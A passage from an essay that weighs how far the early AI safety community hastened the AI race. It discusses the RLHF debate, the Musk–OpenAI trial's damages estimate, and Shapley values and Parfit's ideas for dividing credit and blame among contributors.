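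Paul Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted two days after Microsoft confirmed a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. He had expected the simplest approach to alignment to be training a model to act in ways people rate highly. He also expected this approach to fail eventually, because people can't judge actions they don't understand. But he thought researchers could hardly study the more difficult problems until they got the simple method to work.

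He gave several reasons to think that safety researchers' work on RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income, since training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well and engineers had other ways to fix the most obvious faults. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then somebody else would certainly have developed it. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected any accidental contribution to be small. Even if they had held the method back, he argued, people would have underestimated what the models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they discovered it.

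Habryka replied under the post and summarised his argument the next day in the messages that became *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. He thought RLHF research had been "pushing on a commercialization bottleneck" and had caused a huge rise in investment, and potentially an arms race between Microsoft and Google. On his view, it matters little that there were few safety researchers if they removed the particular obstacle to turning a clever model into a product people would pay for. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

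OpenAI's own experiments give Habryka some support. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company that has to pay for every answer would save a lot of money by using the smaller model. However, the smaller model had also learned from answers written by people. Models with only this training were rated between GPT-3 and the RLHF models, so part of the improvement did not need RLHF.

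Later work also supports Christiano. For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta and several universities trained a model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65 per cent of comparisons, people rated its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But another Meta team, building a chatbot for wide use that same year, credited RLHF with much of its model's quality. The people who supplied the 1,000 examples had also already seen ChatGPT and knew what a good chatbot sounds like.

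A chatbot good enough to start the rush was probably possible without RLHF, though perhaps some months later and with more embarrassing mistakes. Google's managers had kept their chatbots private because of such mistakes, so RLHF may have mattered most to the companies with the most reputation to lose.

The method might also have come from other people. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training programs from human ratings by 2009, with no connection to AI safety. Once language models were good enough to sell, companies would have had a strong reason to try training them the same way.

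### How much of the work did safety people do?

Christiano's argument that safety researchers were a small part of the field depends on which work is counted. In a 2026 LessWrong exchange, one participant accepted that the safety community had done only a small share of all the work that made AI more capable. But the participant argued that it had done a much larger share of the work by people who believed in AGI, because most other researchers did not, and that this was how it came to help create the AGI laboratories. Now that belief in AGI is common, the participant expected each additional person who joins the field out of concern about safety to speed it up much less than before.

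The other participant thought this understated the community's responsibility. In this participant's view, the community did "a very significant fraction" of the work over the previous decade, if that includes helping to start the companies. The participant also argued that people who think for themselves about where AI is going contribute more than their number suggests, because they describe the next steps and then often carry them out. Researchers who started talking about AGI because it became respectable would not, on this view, replace them. The participant gave the example of Anthropic, whose staff took seriously the idea that AI might improve itself when most researchers found it odd. The participant thought this helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind, and arguably overtake them, after starting very far behind.

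Anthropic's success suggests that its beliefs may have helped it, but its founders also included some of the most experienced builders of language models. We can't tell from one company how much it gained from its beliefs and how much from knowing how to train GPT-3.

A group's share of the work does not measure how far it moved the date. A group that did 30 per cent had little effect if others would have done nearly all of that work a month later. But even 3 per cent could have moved the date by years if it included the decision to fund GPT-3.

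### What the firms changed besides the date

Without the three firms, there might have been more specialised AI programs and fewer that try to do everything, because the large companies had profitable uses for AI that did not require one general system. A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* suspected that without concern about AI risk, many of the biggest advances might not have happened, and engineers would still be working out how to get people to click on things. This is too simple, since Google also had translation, search and chatbots to improve.

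The firms also gave some researchers a place to work on safety, but people disagree about how much they achieved there. Habryka thought that about 70 per cent of alignment research, measured by funding and full-time staff, was mainly an effort to make the subject look respectable. One commenter guessed 10 to 20 per cent. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that DeepMind's two alignment teams spent about 10 per cent of their time on such efforts, and had spent about 20 per cent during one project. Another commenter suggested that Habryka and his critics were counting different people as part of the field.

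Even on Shah's figures, this shows only what the teams did. Without DeepMind, some of the same people would have done similar work at universities, with less access to the largest models. Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so a company with no safety mission could also employ such researchers. But it is much less likely that Google would have set up whole teams for them without a laboratory whose founders cared about safety.

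OpenAI was more cautious about some releases than others. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, a decision many researchers thought absurd, and published it nine months later. It offered GPT-3 only as a service so that it could monitor how customers used it and cut off their access. This was also a good way to charge for the model. Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had worried about rivals releasing a chatbot first. Google, which was not founded to make AI safe, had been more cautious than OpenAI.

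Anthropic had a clearer influence in September 2023, when it published a policy requiring stricter safeguards for models found to have more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Companies might have agreed on similar policies under government pressure, but the idea came from people in or near the safety community, and the early adopters were the three firms that community had helped to start. Adopting these policies doesn't show how well companies will keep to them when they become expensive.

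The effect on public attention is probably the largest of these. In May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of three ordinary technology companies probably wouldn't have signed it. As Karnofsky pointed out to Anthropic's critic, releasing ChatGPT later would also have delayed politicians' attention, so anyone who hopes that governments will slow AI down has to weigh this against the harm of an early release.

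The person who helped revive LessWrong thought that, without the people writing there, the direct effort to solve the problem would have been about a hundred times smaller. That figure is as much a guess as the five years. If Habryka was right that talk of the danger made people keener to build AGI, some of the extra attention went to the race to build it. He also worried that RLHF, itself a piece of safety research, would make systems look safe before they were, so that fewer people would take the problem seriously.

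## Dividing credit and blame among many contributors

Even if the AI race would not have happened without the early AI safety community, the community may not deserve most of the blame for it. A claim that something would not have happened without a particular contributor concerns one alternative history, in which that contributor is missing. A claim about how much credit or blame the contributor deserves requires a comparison with everyone else who contributed and a rule for dividing the result among them. Elon Musk made both kinds of claim when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026.

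### Musk's claim to be indispensable

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk in court whether he had given anywhere near the $1 billion mentioned at the laboratory's launch. Musk eventually answered that he had given $38 million in strictly monetary terms, but had also contributed his reputation and ideas. "Without me, it would not exist," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

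Musk had explained his reasons to the jury the day before. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he said, according to Gold, Delouya and Maruf's *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. He said he had also taught them everything he knew and provided the initial funding. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* adds his claim that he hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google and that Larry Page never spoke to him again after that.

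Savitt described a much smaller role for Musk. He said the other founders put in the "sweat equity", while Musk came by every few weeks to give advice and sometimes yelled at people for being slow. He also said Musk left OpenAI for dead when the others refused him full control. Altman gave Musk more credit. He testified that he was still grateful for Musk's early contributions and guidance, and that people had doubted whether OpenAI could raise money without Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

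Musk's money and fame were hard to replace in 2015, so he may well have been necessary for OpenAI to start when it did. His claim to the idea is weaker, because Altman proposed the laboratory in the earliest published email, though they may have discussed it earlier. Altman could also say that OpenAI would not exist without him, perhaps Sutskever could too, and all three could be right.

### An expert's estimate of 50 to 75 per cent

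To put a price on Musk's contribution, his lawyers hired C. Paul Wazzan, an economist and venture capitalist. Wazzan concluded that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 per cent of the value of OpenAI's non-profit, which owns about a quarter of the commercial company.

Wazzan calculated that OpenAI owed between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion, and that Microsoft, which Musk accused of helping OpenAI break its promises, owed another $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion (Washington Examiner, *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The lowest figure for OpenAI is about 1,700 times what Musk gave. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted all of the money to go to OpenAI's non-profit (Fortune, 2026).

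Wazzan based his percentage on four factors:

- Musk's share of the money that OpenAI received before he left its board in 2018
- the stake that Musk would have had in a commercial company, according to a table the founders drew up in 2017
- Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI
- contributions other than money, such as recruiting staff

In OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft attacked all four. Wazzan valued donations from before Musk's departure more highly because he thought early money mattered more to OpenAI's success. This is plausible, since OpenAI had few other funders at first, but the lawyers pointed out that he cited no evidence for it and could not say when the early period ended. The 2017 table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company, which he never did. Wazzan also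 listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, his stake in xAI. That stake may show what Musk could demand when he started a company in 2023, but it is very weak evidence of what he added to a non-profit in 2015.

Their most important objection was that Wazzan had not assessed anybody but Musk. He admitted under questioning that he had worked out no share for Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he said. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was. He also could not say whether Sutskever's work or Musk's recruitment of him had been worth more to OpenAI. Few people could, because if Sutskever would not have come without Musk, OpenAI needed both.

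### The court's order and the verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless allowed Wazzan to present his estimate. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026), she wrote that the issue was whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had explained why each factor mattered, and that an unusual method was acceptable because start-ups are hard to value and the facts of the case were unusual. If he had picked convenient factors, the jury could weigh that in deciding how much to believe him.

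She also rejected the objection about other contributors, saying that Wazzan's report did compare Musk's contributions with theirs. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that any such comparison covered only money, while Wazzan's percentage covered everything. They had also complained that he had not shown which of OpenAI's gains came from the alleged wrongdoing. She answered that a damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and leave other witnesses to prove causation.

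Gonzalez Rogers admitted Wazzan's evidence without endorsing it. At a hearing on 13 March, she said that the jury would understand he was "pulling these numbers out of the air" and that she did not find him particularly persuasive. PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*, which relays the *Financial Times* report of the hearing, gives a practical reason for admitting the evidence. Musk had no other evidence of damages, so excluding Wazzan would have prevented the trial.

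On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict also cut short the part of the trial about remedies, for which experts hired by OpenAI and Microsoft had written replies to Wazzan, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI would have existed without Musk or what share of it he deserved.

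### Why but-for claims do not add up

Suppose Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Without Alice's money the project would fail, so her gift made a difference of 15 units, and the same is true of Bob's. If each claims full credit for that difference, their claims add up to 30 units, although the project did only 15.

The opposite happens when either contributor alone would have been enough. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. Without either man, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so by the but-for test neither made any difference. Their credits add up to zero, even though both of them invented it.

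Both examples come from Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, who recommends a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To use it, imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. Then average this over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* would achieve alone, and there are *n* contributors in all, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is

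*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of people in it. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Two contributors can arrive in only two orders. If both are necessary for a result worth 100, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each averages 50 across the two orders. If either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 50.

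| | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| What one achieves alone | 0 | 100 |
| What both achieve together | 100 | 100 |
| But-for difference of each | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of the but-for differences | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

Shapley values divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total, and people who would add the same amount to any group get the same share. But a movement could get half the credit whether it was essential to a technology's development or its absence would have changed nothing, so its share alone doesn't show whether the technology was coming anyway.

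### What Musk's share would depend on

Applying Shapley's rule to OpenAI would require estimating what every combination of contributors could have achieved, which is far more than Wazzan attempted. A few simple cases still show what his percentage implies.

If Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all indispensable, each would get 25 per cent of the credit. If Microsoft was also indispensable, because it paid for the computers, each share would fall to 20 per cent. Musk gets more than half only if other people were easier to replace than he was. In a similar example from Sempere, an organisation needs to fill one post and has three equally good applicants. The organisation gets 75 per cent of the credit for the work, and each applicant gets about 8 per cent. Musk would likewise get 75 per cent, Wazzan's upper figure, if he was indispensable and any one of the other three founders would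 have been enough. That is hard to believe, because the laboratory needed a leading researcher as well as someone to organise it and raise money.

The result also depends on how we group the contributors. Sempere imagines an Indian state whose government vaccinates three million people, and a charity that sends out reminders and so gets another 500,000 vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of those vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, even though nobody has done anything differently. Similarly, Musk's share would be 50 per cent if he and "the other guys" were two necessary parties, and much smaller if each of the others counted separately.

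Critics of the AI safety community must also choose whether to treat it as one contributor alongside Google, the AI researchers and the investors, or to count Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and the rest individually. They should divide credit for any gains in safety using the same grouping they use to divide blame.

### Choosing what to do

A fair share of the credit can be a bad guide to action. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 and cannot get it back. Alice can complete the joint project, which would do 15 units of good, or spend her $1,000 on another project that would do 10. Her share of the joint project would be 7.5 units, so if she compares shares, she will choose the other project and waste Bob's money. If she compares what happens with and without her gift, she will complete the joint project.

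The philosopher Derek Parfit had already made this objection to sharing out benefits in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place. If you divide the hundred lives equally among the four rescuers, joining them seems to save 25 people, which is better than ten. But the miners will survive either way, so joining saves none of them and leaves the ten other people to die.

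The Shapley value divides the hundred lives equally among all five possible rescuers, so it still credits you with 20. A defender of Shapley values can reply that the other rescuers' decisions are already settled, so you should treat them as part of the situation and not as contributors. That leaves one contributor, and Sempere points out that the Shapley value for a single contributor is the but-for difference. This is a good reply, but the answer then comes entirely from the but-for difference.

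Sempere's case is stronger when nobody has decided yet. He imagines twenty people who can either join one project that does 100 units of good and needs all of them, or each do ten units of good alone. Anyone who expects the other nineteen to join will calculate that joining adds 100 units and working alone adds only ten. If all twenty reason this way, they will do 100 units of good instead of the 200 they could have done by working alone. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people who work together can give themselves too much credit and make worse decisions if they reason carelessly about counterfactuals.

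But these people could also avoid the mistake by comparing the two plans as a group. They would see that one produces 200 units and the other 100, without working out anybody's share. A donor deciding in 2021 whether to invest in Anthropic needed to estimate what would happen with and without the investment. Several donors deciding together needed to make the same estimate for their combined money. Shares are more useful for dividing a prize, or for deciding who should pay for damage that has already happened.

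### Blame for a result that nobody could have prevented alone

If each of several people can say that the others would have done the harm anyway, the but-for test seems to excuse them all. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that one act makes nobody worse off.

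Sempere applies Shapley's rule to a case in which ten people each make and release a copy of GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. No single person makes any difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the rule assigns each of them a tenth of the blame.

By the same reasoning, the founders of the AI companies may share responsibility for the race between them, even if each was right that the others would carry on without them. The case for blaming them is weaker if they joined a dangerous race to make it safer, because they may then do more good than harm.

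Parfit also limited the group that does the harm to the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. We therefore cannot blame everyone who read LessWrong in 2012 just because some readers went on to start or fund AI companies. Most of those readers could all have read something else without changing the outcome.

Shapley's rule is less reliable here, because it can assign blame to people who did nothing. Suppose DeepMind brought AGI forward by ten months, with help from the community's contacts in finding money. Without that help, it would have waited for an outside investor and brought AGI forward by only six months. In either case, the company needed its founders. These figures are invented, but the two methods do differ.

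| | But-for difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders | 10 months | 6 months |
| The community's contacts | 4 months | 3 months |
| The outside investor, who never had to pay | 0 months | 1 month |
| Sum | 14 months | 10 months |

In this example, the community hastened AI by four months. The Shapley value attributes only three of those months to the community and the fourth to an investor who never put any money into DeepMind. When dividing a prize, it may be reasonable to give a willing substitute some credit, since the substitute's offer made the project more secure, but it is much harder to justify blaming the substitute for an investment that someone else made.

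### Whether anyone could have foreseen the race

People are not usually to blame for everything they cause. In the *Wagon Mound* case, decided in 1961, oil leaked from a ship of that name into Sydney Harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. Although the leak was a cause of the fire, the judges held that the company operating the ship was not liable for it in negligence, because a reasonable person in the company's position would not have foreseen that the oil could burn on water.

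What the AI safety community could have foreseen depends on the date. In 2000 Yudkowsky was still an enthusiast for AGI, so he could hardly have foreseen that warnings about it would start a race. By 2011 Shane Legg was saying publicly that awareness of the danger might set off an arms race. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model in which competing teams neglect safety to finish first, and adding more teams can increase the danger. The history of the atomic bomb was also available as an example.

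The people who helped DeepMind could have foreseen the general danger without predicting the actual events. In 2010 few people would have guessed that a $2 million investment in a London start-up would help to alarm Musk and Altman into starting a rival, OpenAI, five years later. But DeepMind's founders told investors that they intended to build AGI, so anyone who already believed that AGI could kill everyone could have seen a risk in helping them. Whether the risk was reasonable depends on what the helpers expected in return, such as founders who would listen to warnings, and on how likely it seemed that less careful people would otherwise build AGI first.

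People who warned about AI have another defence, which is that others chose how to respond. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we usually hold that person responsible rather than those who made it possible. Altman had read Bostrom's book and decided to build the technology it warned about, which Bostrom had not asked him to do. This defence is weaker for a donor, who gives money so that the recipient can carry out a particular plan, and for anyone who had good reason to expect that listeners would respond by building AGI.

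On this view, Anthropic's early backers have less of an excuse than DeepMind's, because by 2021 they had OpenAI's example. They could foresee that a third company might speed up AI development, even if they thought its safety research would be worth it. If they were wrong about that, we could fairly blame them for bad judgement, but not for missing a danger that nobody had pointed out.

The two questions can also have different answers for the same person. Someone who introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010 might have hastened AGI by years and still be blameless. An investor who backed a reckless laboratory that already had all the money it needed might be blameworthy without having changed the date. Before closing the Lightcone offices in 2023, Habryka had to judge what the people working there would do next, but he did not have to settle who was to blame.
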